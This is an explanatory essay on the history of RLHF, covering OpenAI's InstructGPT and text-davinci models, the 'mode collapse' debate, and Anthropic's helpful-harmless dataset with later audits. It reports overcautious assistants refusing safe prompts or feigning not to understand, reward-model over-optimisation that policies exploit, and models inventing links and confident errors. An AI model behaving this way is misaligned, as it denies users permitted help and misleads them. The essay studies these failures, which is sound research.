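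The paper also appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference that asks researchers to complete a checklist on openness. Ouyang and colleagues said on the checklist that they had specified all the training details. They answered "no" when asked whether they had included the code and data needed to reproduce the main experiments, the full text of the labelers' instructions (which they called "very long"), the labelers' hourly wage and total pay, and the type of computing hardware.

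A small public repository accompanies the paper but does not contain the full training pipeline. SourceForge's *Following Instructions with Feedback* (2025) lists the repository's contents as a description of the models and their limitations, samples of their output on standard tests, and labeling guidelines.

OpenAI did not release the weights of the InstructGPT models or of the reward model. Two years earlier, it had released a summarising model trained with human feedback (OpenAI, *Model Card*, 2020), which had 1.3 billion parameters, the same as the smallest InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues discuss the trade-off in general terms, saying that harmful uses are hard to limit once a model's weights are public, while access through a company's own service allows monitoring but leaves that company to decide what is permissible.

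OpenAI also kept the example answers and comparisons private, and later reused InstructGPT data to train ChatGPT. Privacy is an obvious reason to withhold customers' prompts, since the notice customers saw in the Playground covered training but not publication. It is a weaker reason to withhold the nearly 18,000 training prompts from labelers and the accompanying answers and rankings.

The most serious gap in what OpenAI published is the missing comparison data. Outsiders could use it to check whether labelers really favoured hedged answers, whether they chose longer ones, and how often they preferred an answer they had marked as containing invented facts.

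## Which of OpenAI's instruction models were trained with RLHF

The first general instruction model that OpenAI listed as trained with reinforcement learning was text-davinci-003, released on November 28, 2022. The models its customers used for most of that year had learned by imitating selected answers, but OpenAI disclosed this only later. In the meantime, many outside researchers believed those models were trained with RLHF and attributed habits they saw in them to it. One widely read post named RLHF in its title.

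### The announcement and its footnote

On January 27, 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its API, the service through which developers pay to use its models. It called RLHF "our core technique" for training InstructGPT and described the comparisons, the reward model and PPO. The announcement distinguished the research models from the ones on sale only in the footnote about a "similar but slightly different" method, which did not suggest that the difference was important.

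The trade press took the main text at its word. InfoQ's *OpenAI Introduces InstructGPT Language Model to Follow Human Instructions* (2022) reported in February that OpenAI had used RLHF to fine-tune GPT-3 and had made the result its new default. The models customers got were text-davinci-001 and, from March, text-davinci-002. ("Davinci" was OpenAI's name for the largest size of GPT-3.)

### What text-davinci-002 did

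In early November 2022, a researcher who writes as janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, published a post on the forum LessWrong called "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", since retitled *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022). The term "mode collapse" comes from image generators that get stuck producing a few kinds of picture. janus used it for a language model's drastic bias towards particular answers and patterns.

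When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly produced the reply that there is no one answer to this question. It often assigned the next token a probability above 99%, so repeated samples were nearly identical. It produced almost the same reply to "Are AIs real?" The original GPT-3 base model, davinci, produced varied replies.

janus first suspected that the model had seen too many examples of tactful answers to controversial questions and was treating bugs as one more controversy. That explanation looked weaker after an experiment with fiction. The prompt began a story, in the clipped style of the message board 4chan, about a lawyer hired by a Google chatbot. In sample after sample the lawyer walked out just as the story was getting started. OpenAI's training data can hardly have included many stories like that.

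Random numbers gave the clearest measurements. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, an unbiased model would give each number a probability of about 1%. Davinci came fairly close, though 42 was slightly more likely than the other numbers. With text-davinci-002, the most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70% depending on the prompt. People are bad at picking random numbers too, so janus also tried prompts in which a fair die had produced the number. text-davinci-002 was then most likely to give the highest number available. But when the prompt looked like a Python session, its choices were spread more evenly than davinci's. It could therefore still produce a fairly even spread, but it seldom did so in a question-and-answer format.

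janus also edited the model's answers partway through and let it carry on. One edit had some people believing in bugs because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model worked this into its answer, then closed with the same sentence as before, word for word, leaving the matter to the individual. janus called such endings attractors. Some edits did break the pattern, and after one of them the model said that bugs are probably real.

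A natural objection is that the model was only sampling too cautiously. Developers control this with a setting called temperature, T, which changes each token's probability p as follows:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature (T) of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten them. janus found that raising T to 1.4 made little difference to the bug answers, while 1.9 soon turned them into word salad. In an invented example that shows how both can happen, the favourite token has a probability of 99%, a sensible alternative has 0.1%, and each of 50,000 nonsense tokens is a hundred-millionth as likely as the favourite. The favourite is 990 times as likely as the alternative at T = 1, 138 times at T = 1.4, and still 38 times at T = 1.9. But at T = 1.9 the nonsense tokens, taken together, are about three times as likely as the favourite.

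Developers want some loss of variety in an assistant. Replying to janus, one commenter pointed out that if a model assigns a claim an 80% chance of being true, it should answer "probably" every time, not "yes" in four samples out of five. This is a good argument for consistent answers to factual questions, but it doesn't apply to the random numbers, where the user has asked for variety.

### Why RLHF got the blame, and the correction

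janus had reasons beyond the announcement for blaming RLHF. Predicting text rewards a model for spreading its probabilities as widely as the evidence allows, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for finding something that scores well and repeating it. There were also precedents. OpenAI's over-optimised summarising model had ended post after post with the same plea for help. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of modern RLHF, had told janus about another OpenAI model, over-optimised to write positive text, whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. At least once it broke off a story and started an unrelated one to get there.

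Those two cases show that RLHF can produce this sort of behaviour, but not that it did so in text-davinci-002. On November 19, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), after "multiple credible sources" said that OpenAI had not trained the model with RLHF. Over several months, janus had discussed the odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, some of them presumably in a position to know, and had taken their silence as confirmation. janus apologised for adding to a "misinformation cascade" and found OpenAI's January footnote only afterwards.

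The observations survived the correction, since they did not depend on how OpenAI had trained the model. What they had lost was their explanation.

### The model index

OpenAI supplied the missing facts in a web page called "Model index for researchers". For the three main models it gave the following:

| Model | Built from | Training method listed |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
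| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a newer base model | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | An improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO with a reward model |

FeedME was OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues had collected the same kind of 1-to-7 score but used it only to evaluate finished models, whereas FeedME used it to select outputs for training the next model.

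The index also introduced the name GPT-3.5 for the newer models, a series that later gave rise to ChatGPT. Until then, outsiders hadn't known that text-davinci-002 was no longer built on GPT-3. Anyone who compared it with davinci, as janus did, was therefore comparing different base models as well as different kinds of training. janus had suspected that the base models differed, and noted that code-davinci-002 produced random numbers much as davinci did. If that observation is right, the change of base model does not explain why text-davinci-002 gave 97 so often.

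It is unclear when OpenAI first put the index online. In later arguments about it, people dated it to October 2022. But in mid-November janus knew only of the footnote, and a commenter who called the index newly released was already describing its entry for text-davinci-003. Perhaps an early version went up and few people noticed.

The "forthcoming publication" that OpenAI promised in January seems never to have appeared. The index defines FeedME in one sentence. It doesn't give the number of examples, the share written by people, the models that produced the rest, or a test comparing the method with PPO, all of which a paper would have included.

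### How different is FeedME from RLHF?

FeedME omits two of the three steps in the InstructGPT paper, training a reward model and reinforcement learning. It trains the model to imitate a fixed set of good answers. Answers rated 6 are left out of the training set along with those rated 1, so the model can't learn from the difference between them. In RLHF, the model keeps writing new answers during training and learns from the bad ones too.

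The mathematics brings the two methods closer together. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in the direction

average of [ R(y) × gradient of log π(y|x) ]

where R(y) is the reward for answer y, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer to prompt x, and the gradient is the change in weights that would raise log π(y|x) fastest. Set R to 1 for answers that labelers rate 7 and to 0 for all others. The low-rated answers drop out, and what remains is ordinary imitation of the top-rated ones. If those answers came from the very model in training, the first update would be the same under both methods (leaving aside the answers written by people). After that they part ways, because reinforcement learning draws fresh answers from the changed model and FeedME goes back to its fixed set.

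It therefore matters which models wrote the top-rated answers. When asked, OpenAI's Jan Leike said the answers came from "a mix of previously trained models", with few or none from base models. Leike did not say how those earlier models had been trained. Some may have been RLHF models like the ones in the InstructGPT paper. If so, text-davinci-002 could have acquired RLHF-trained behaviour by being trained on their answers, without any reinforcement learning of its own, and janus's original title would have been partly right. But the earlier models might equally have been trained with supervised fine-tuning or previous rounds of FeedME. OpenAI has not published enough to determine which.

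The entry for text-davinci-003 has a similar gap, because OpenAI did not specify which model PPO training started from. If that model was trained with FeedME, some of the behaviour users saw in text-davinci-003 also came from imitation.

### Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003

Once the index was public, the two models looked like a natural experiment, because they belonged to the same series and only one was trained with reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* was an early attempt to compare them. Scale had an interest in the result because it supplied OpenAI with labelers, and it wrote in the same article that it was proud to provide the human feedback.

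Scale had both models sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews. Without examples, the newer model was ahead by more than 30%, according to Scale. It also wrote longer summaries. When asked for one sentence, it averaged 42 words to the older model's 23, and its shortest summary was 32 words. One would expect longer answers from training with a reward model that favours length, like the one Stiennon and colleagues had found in 2020. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of PPO.

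In March 2023, another Conjecture post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of janus's tests. The preference for 97 appeared in text-davinci-002 but not in text-davinci-003, the one of the two that was trained with RLHF. Across several number prompts, neither kind of training consistently lowered entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities. The lawyer who walks out also appeared in six of ten samples from davinci, though these were generated at a low temperature (0.3), which makes any model more repetitive.

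The post suggests the KL penalty as a possible reason, since it limits how much variety the policy can lose, and supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. But in the InstructGPT recipe, the penalty measures drift from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so it does nothing to restore any variety that model has lost.

The post also argues that RLHF samples probably did not cause the collapse in text-davinci-002, because text-davinci-003 is an RLHF model and does not show the same collapse. That inference seems hasty, because text-davinci-003 came later and its behaviour is weak evidence about whichever models produced the answers that text-davinci-002 copied.

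One commenter was unconvinced for a different reason. This person had found davinci the most varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 the least. The commenter had spent an evening writing Japanese waka verse with text-davinci-003 without getting a single usable poem, while text-davinci-002 switched topics and forms without trouble. The commenter argued that next-token entropy is the wrong thing to measure, because a model could end every story at a wedding even if there were many likely options for each word along the way. The post's author agreed that this kind of sameness is hard to measure, and had tried comparing whole answers by meaning but gave up.

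Both sides can be right, because text-davinci-002 varied less when choosing random numbers, text-davinci-003 varied less when writing poems, and "mode collapse" covers both. Later usage is just as broad. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, applies the term to a loss of variety after either RLHF or instruction tuning.

### Whose opinions the models reflect

The same confusion affects a better-known result. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a paper by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at Stanford, tested six language models from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls of Americans. The researchers compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of people who had chosen it, both in the whole population and in 60 demographic groups.

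Their score for each question is

1 − (distance between the two sets of answers) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options in order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". The distance is the average number of steps along the scale by which answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Suppose a question has four options and people split evenly between the first two. A model that puts all its probability on the first option has to move half of it by one step, so the distance is 0.5 and the score is 1 − 0.5/3, or about 0.83. The model loses points although no answer was more popular than the one it chose. A low score can therefore mean unusual opinions, or too much certainty about common ones.

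Averaged over the questions, davinci scored 0.791 for similarity to the US population and text-davinci-003 scored 0.700, according to *The Politics of Language Models*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The average demographic group scored 0.949 and the least typical one 0.865. text-davinci-003 was somewhat closer to Democrats (0.718) than to Republicans (0.679), but it resembled Democrats less than even the least typical group resembled the country as a whole. Telling it to answer as a Democrat or a Republican raised its scores for those parties to 0.767 and 0.748, respectively.

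In a policy brief on the work that September, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) wrote that models tuned with RLHF are "more aligned with left-leaning, liberal views". They added that language models represent people over 65, widowed people and regular churchgoers especially poorly. The study did not test whether this was connected to OpenAI's labelers, about three quarters of whom were under 35 in the small InstructGPT survey.

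How much of the liberal tilt can be attributed to RLHF depends on which models the model index lists as trained with it. The paper cites the index and labels text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as supervised models, although some of its captions describe a wider group as "RLHF trained". That leaves text-davinci-003 as the only OpenAI model in the study with confirmed RLHF. The tilt already appears in text-davinci-002, so reinforcement learning was not needed to produce it. The drop from 0.791 to 0.700 is between a GPT-3 base model and a finished GPT-3.5 model, so it includes the effect of changing the base model.

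*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* found that text-davinci-003, unlike the other models, often put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. janus had reported the same extreme confidence in text-davinci-002, but here it appeared in the RLHF model, text-davinci-003, and not in the FeedME model, text-davinci-002. This confidence accounts for at least part of the low score, for the reason given above.

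The evidence supports the brief's broader claim, that models tuned with human feedback represent the public less well than models without it, better than its claim about RLHF. Human judgements shaped all three text-davinci models. Labelers could have passed on their opinions by writing answers, by giving answers the top score of 7 or by helping to train a reward model, and the survey results don't show which.

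### Did OpenAI lie?

The question came up again on LessWrong in February 2025. One commenter had thought OpenAI was deceitful in other matters but generally honest about its research, and no longer thought so because of this episode, which they called "a pretty definitive case of lying". Another replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed text-davinci-002 was the InstructGPT model from the paper. In this view, the documentation was easy to misread, and the company did little to correct the misreading, though some of its researchers did correct it.

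The first commenter asked for one example of an outsider who had read the announcement correctly between January and October 2022, before the index appeared. Leike's public clarification did not count because it came later. The commenter argued that if everybody had misread the text, OpenAI had either lied or been extremely misleading for ten months, but was less sure about the period after the index appeared.

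The footnote makes it hard to show that OpenAI lied outright, because it disclosed on the day of the announcement that the models on sale were trained with a different method. The charge that OpenAI misled readers is much stronger. It described the method as "slightly different" even though it involved no reward model or reinforcement learning, and it used the name InstructGPT for both sets of models. The public record has no evidence either way on whether anyone intended to mislead. If many of the top-rated answers came from RLHF models, OpenAI may have thought "slightly different" was fair.

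OpenAI has since taken the model index down, but a public web archive has a copy. The models themselves are harder to recover. In March 2023 OpenAI began removing access to code-davinci-002, the base model needed to measure what FeedME had changed.

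## Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant and its public data

In April 2022, a month after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the AI company Anthropic described how it had trained a chat assistant with RLHF. Unlike OpenAI, it also published its labelers' choices between pairs of responses. Outsiders could read these choices, train their own models on them and look for the source of the assistant's habits, including its tendency to dodge sensitive questions.

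In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) treated helpfulness and harmlessness as two goals and collected separate comparisons for each. They did not focus on honesty, because they expected other methods to improve it more efficiently.

### Collecting the comparisons

Labelers chatted with a model, nearly always one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked one, and the conversation went on from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

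In the helpfulness task, labelers asked for advice, information or help with writing, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other task, called red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. For training, Anthropic reversed the red-teaming choices, so the less harmful reply counted as the better one.

The data came in three batches:

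| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model's best reply out of several (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF models, retrained roughly every week for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

The weekly retraining gave the reward model new comparisons of the policy's improved replies, and labelers preferred the resulting assistants. To check that the benefit did not come only from having more data, the researchers trained one model on 44,000 base comparisons and another on 44,000 comparisons drawn equally from all three batches. Labelers preferred the model trained on all three.

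However, almost all the harm comparisons used replies from the starting model, so labelers had few chances to see and prefer a thoughtful reply to a harmful request.

### The labelers

Anthropic found its labelers on Upwork and on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Early in the project, about 20 people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept working with those who wrote well and varied their topics, expecting good writers to also be good judges. Unlike OpenAI, they did not select labelers for agreeing with them. The regular group had about 30 people, while a larger pool did mainly red teaming.

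The Mechanical Turk labelers all lived in the United States, whereas few of OpenAI's survey respondents were American. In Anthropic's survey, 82% of the 115 respondents from the larger pool and 68% of the 28 from the regular group described themselves as white.

Bai and colleagues mostly let labelers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They did warn labelers on the helpfulness task about invented statistics and about replies in which the model claims to have pets or a son. For red teaming, they asked labelers to make the model behave badly, without defining harm.

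When the researchers judged about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the labelers about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's summarisation project. They suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, since the reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labelers did, which suggests that some of the labelers' disagreement was random error that averaged out over many comparisons.

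### Training

Anthropic started from a model trained to behave as if a set of example dialogues always preceded the conversation. It skipped the first step of InstructGPT's training, which used answers written by labelers. Anthropic's reward models had up to 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for OpenAI's. Anthropic trained them on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before training them on comparisons from labelers.

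The KL penalty was very light, with a coefficient of 0.001, a twentieth of the value OpenAI used. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually took less than 0.1 off the reward. The researchers thought it might have been unnecessary.

They did notice a regularity in how far the policy moved. For much of training,

gain in reward ≈ constant × √(KL divergence)

so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. If training changes the policy by a small amount d, the reward changes in proportion to d. The KL divergence starts at its minimum of zero and therefore grows in proportion to d², which gives the square root. The pattern suggests that most of the training stayed close to the starting model. It may have been selecting among things the model could already do, though Bai and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture.

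### Helpfulness against harmlessness

A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than guessing at identifying the less harmful reply, and one trained only on harm comparisons did far worse than guessing at identifying the more helpful one. This makes sense because the more helpful reply usually does what the user asks, which is usually the wrong thing to do in red teaming.

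A reward model trained on both kinds of data could learn to tell the two situations apart, and large ones did so more reliably. In one experiment the researchers changed how much the harm comparisons counted:

total loss = helpfulness loss + λ × harm loss

Raising λ from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Some conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness remained in the finished assistants, because labelers who judged helpfulness alone preferred a model trained only to be helpful.

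Size also determined whether RLHF made models worse at other tasks, an effect OpenAI had described as an "alignment tax". Across seven benchmarks, small models lost accuracy when the prompt had no worked examples, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as before. Bai and colleagues point out that the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. They also found that RLHF improved the programming of a large model trained on code, but that adding example dialogues to its prompt worked slightly better.

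In a footnote to "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback", Anthropic's researchers warn that studying alignment only in small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. The warning applies to later work that uses the data they released.

### The split reward-model experiment

To check for over-optimisation without paying for new human judgements, the researchers split the first two batches of comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its replies with both.

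The two reward models' scores rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples (its own replies, not human comparisons). After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The policy had begun to exploit peculiarities that this model had learned from its half of the data and the other had not. Larger reward models were harder to exploit.

This method can find only some of the faults in a reward model. Both halves came from the same labelers and models, so if labelers consistently favoured a bad kind of reply, both scores would rise and the experiment would not detect the fault. The researchers acknowledge that the two reward models may fail in the same way. They also collected new human comparisons for their final models, and labelers liked the trained policies less than the reward model had predicted. Much of that gap arose because labelers'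 real conversations differed from the prompts used to measure the reward.

### Dead links and plausible errors

One such shared fault involved web links. The model had no internet access and often made up links, and labelers often preferred the replies that contained them, although clicking a link would have shown it was fake. Bai and colleagues had told labelers that "lying isn't helpful", and their detailed guidance said to view any link with great suspicion. They had not expected labelers to do much fact-checking, and labelers evidently did little.

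The reward model learned to favour replies that looked well informed. In one test, Anthropic's researchers wrote two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other was a confident explanation with several errors, including the wrong number of electors. The reward model scored the second much higher. It had been trained only on text written by models, so the fact that people wrote these replies may partly explain the error.

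A comparison with professional writers shows how hard such errors are to catch. Labelers preferred the assistant's replies to the writers' 56% of the time, mostly on easy questions. Asked about the origin of the word "gaol", the assistant cited the Old French "gaolie" and the Medieval Latin "gaolium", while the writer gave "gayole" and "gabiola". Few labelers would know the difference, and they can't penalise a mistake they don't notice.

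### Why the assistant became evasive

When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the finished assistant replied that it did not understand the question. When asked whether one skin colour is better, it said that it was just an AI assistant and had no opinion. For each prompt, the researchers generated 17 replies and printed the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. Earlier versions had been worse, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

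Bai and colleagues trace the problem to the way they collected the harm data. Because labelers picked the more harmful reply at every turn, each conversation grew steadily more harmful. After the first turn, the data contained almost no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The data taught the model what not to say, and the model could avoid saying any of it by replying "I can't answer that."

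Refusing is also easy to learn, because the policy only has to recognise that a request looks dangerous and produce a stock phrase, whereas being helpful takes a different answer each time. During training, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range in the human data while its helpfulness scores were still in the middle. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. They partly corrected this by increasing the share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

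Anthropic's researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". Training such a model would have required labelers to pick the best reply, but in early trials some labelers had found it confusing to provoke the model while also choosing its least harmful reply.

### Constitutional AI

Eight months later, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harm labels with a language model's judgements. People still supplied the helpfulness comparisons. For harm, they supplied 16 short written principles, which the paper calls a constitution.

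The method begins with supervised fine-tuning. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic's helpful model at first gave shoplifting tips, as InstructGPT had when asked the same question. Its rewritten answer advised against theft and suggested food banks and assistance programmes. The researchers repeated the cycle four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

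Next comes reinforcement learning. The new model writes two replies to a harmful prompt, and another language model reads both as options A and B in a multiple-choice question. One version of the question asks which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The probability p that this second model assigns to A becomes the training target for the reward model:

loss = −[ p × log P + (1 − p) × log(1 − P) ]

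P is again the reward model's own prediction that A is better. A human choice would set p to 1 or 0, but here p can be a value such as 0.7, so the reward model also learns how close the decision was. The final reward model learned from 182,831 such AI judgements of harm and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness.

The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive", and labelers rated it less harmful than the assistant trained on human harm labels. But Anthropic had told the labelers in these tests to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The older harm data came from labelers who had no such instruction, which put the model trained on it at a disadvantage, as Anthropic acknowledges in the December paper. The experiment does not include human harm labels collected under the new instruction, so it can't show whether the improvement came from using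 AI judges or from changing the instruction.

Training on AI feedback also led to its own kind of over-optimisation, in which models trained for too long became harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most replies. One model answered a question about white superiority by condemning racism and then assuring the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

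Another reason Bai and colleagues give for preferring written principles is that tens of thousands of labels, even public ones, reveal little about a developer's aims, because nobody can read and summarise them all. Auditors have since tried to summarise Anthropic's own labels by reading a sample and training models on the rest.

### What auditors found in the data

Anthropic released the helpfulness comparisons with the April paper and the harm comparisons later. Bai and colleagues argued that publishing a powerful model can do harm, but that this argument does not apply to data about how models should behave. They also anticipated objections about users' privacy, and proposed that developers keep such data separate from commercial data so that they can share it.

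The dataset became a standard research tool. By the time of the most detailed audit, researchers had cited the April paper more than 1,000 times and used the data to train over 200 models. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, counted words and topics in the data, sorted the red-teaming prompts into clusters and read a tenth of the harm comparisons. In each comparison they labelled the reply that counted as the harmless one:

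| Label | Meaning | Share of 4,200 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The model declines for safety reasons or explains the harm | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | The reply is harmless only because the model fails, for example by misunderstanding or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful | The reply helps with the request or expresses a harmful opinion, but the alternative was worse | 43.7% |

In one conversation, a user posing as a detective asks whom to frame for a murder and suggests a homeless man who is already in jail. In the "harmless" reply, the assistant asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. In the rejected reply, it proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well.

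The auditors labelled the replies themselves, most of them only once. When they relabelled 400 replies, the share in each category hardly changed, but agreement on individual replies was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). For categories of these sizes, that means they chose the same label about 70% of the time. The overall shares are therefore more reliable than any single label.

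The prompts varied just as widely. Some labelers asked about violent crime, while others asked whether time flows only forward or what the model would spell in alphabet soup. The data does not record how serious each case is, so a reward model learns from all of them with equal weight.

Even a choice between two bad replies carries information about which is worse, so a high share of harmful "harmless" replies does not in itself mean that the data teaches harm. The unhelpful replies are a bigger problem. If annotators prefer a failure to understand over a harmful answer in thousands of comparisons, a policy can earn a high score by failing to understand. The April paper had attributed evasiveness to the lack of good refusals, and the audit's count of about one reply in eight supports that explanation.

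### Training new models on the data

To find out what models learn from the data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models that had no extensive safety training: GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They trained one version of each on the helpfulness data alone, one on all the data, and one on all the data except comparisons whose prompts contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

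They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred replies, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. DPO trains the model on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model:

loss = −log sigmoid( β × [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] )

Here w is the preferred reply, l is the other, π(w) is the probability the model in training gives to w, and π₀(w) is the probability it gave w before DPO began. This is the reward model's loss from earlier, with each reply's score replaced by β times its log-ratio.

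The auditors then tested how often the models refused 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones from a collection called XSTest. The safe prompts contain words that might set off a refusal, as in a question about how Skynet wiped out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
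| | Everything | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| | Everything | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| | Everything | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The harm data clearly taught the models to refuse, but many of the refusals were failures to engage. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on all the data said it did not understand the question. The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", a method that can't distinguish a principled refusal from confusion.

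The refusals were also uneven across demographic groups. The auditors inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest questions about nonsensical discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the questions that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". This broadly matches the data, in which "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness conversations, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming ones. A model can therefore learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of danger.

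Removing the comparisons with identity terms, only about 4% of the data, lowered refusals for almost every group, which is good evidence that the association came from the data. Those comparisons do not explain most of the excessive caution, though, because GPT-2 still refused 23% of XSTest's safe prompts. The questions about groups also all resemble questions about prejudice, so the 92% refusal rate does not apply to every mention of African Americans.

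The audit's training differed from Anthropic's in ways that could exaggerate the problem. The audit first trained its models to imitate the preferred replies, which Anthropic never did, and nearly half of the preferred replies in the harm data were failures. Its largest model was also about a nineteenth the size of Anthropic's, in the range where Bai and colleagues had found that RLHF does more damage. But Anthropic's much larger assistant also claimed not to understand the question about homeless people, so the data probably encourages this behaviour under either method, though the rates for a large model could be quite different.

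Chehbouni and colleagues also surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the April paper. Only 16 used the data, and half of those used it only to test training algorithms. About half of the 100 mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and safety, often describing it as unavoidable. The auditors blame poor data and oversimplified goals for much of it. Constitutional AI partly supports them, since changing the harm labels reduced the conflict. But better data cannot remove the trade-off entirely, because a user who wants help with a crime will find any refusal unhelpful.

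### Estimates of labelling error in 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have mostly looked for wrong labels rather than examining what the conversations contain. *RLTHF: Targeted Human Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a reward model on all the human labels and found that its predictions differed from 25% of them. Reversing those labels before DPO raised the trained model's win rate against a supervised model from 51.0% to 55.7%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated that 39% of the labels were noisy, compared with under 4% in HelpSteer, another human-labelled dataset.

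Neither figure is a count of known mistakes, because there are no correct answers to check the labels against. Anthropic's reward models had disagreed with labelers on 26% to 33% of new comparisons, depending on the batch, so a disagreement rate of 25% is unsurprising. The disagreements may come from careless labels, close calls or tastes that most labelers did not share. The gain from reversing labels suggests that many were careless, but it could also come from making the data more uniform and easier to learn.

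The low agreement between labelers and Anthropic's researchers is not enough to determine how often the labelers were wrong. If every comparison had a right answer, and labelers and researchers each missed it a quarter of the time, independently, they would disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of comparisons, almost exactly the 37% Anthropic found. If the researchers were always right, the same disagreement would mean that labelers were wrong 37% of the time.

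Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, question whether a right answer exists. They argue that people often make up a preference on the spot when asked for one. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Anthropic's data is poorly suited to this test because each comparison normally has only one opinion, from the person who held the conversation.

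Researchers still train on the data and sometimes misdescribe it. The data predates Anthropic's Constitutional AI programme, which replaced the human harm labels, and labelers judged each pair on either helpfulness or harmlessness, not both. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) nevertheless attributes the data to that programme and describes the chosen replies as both more helpful and less harmful.

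### What the audits can say about Claude

Anthropic has not published the training data for Claude, its commercial assistant. The audits describe data that Anthropic used for research models in 2022. Chehbouni and colleagues did not test any Anthropic models, so the refusal rates they reported are not estimates for Claude.

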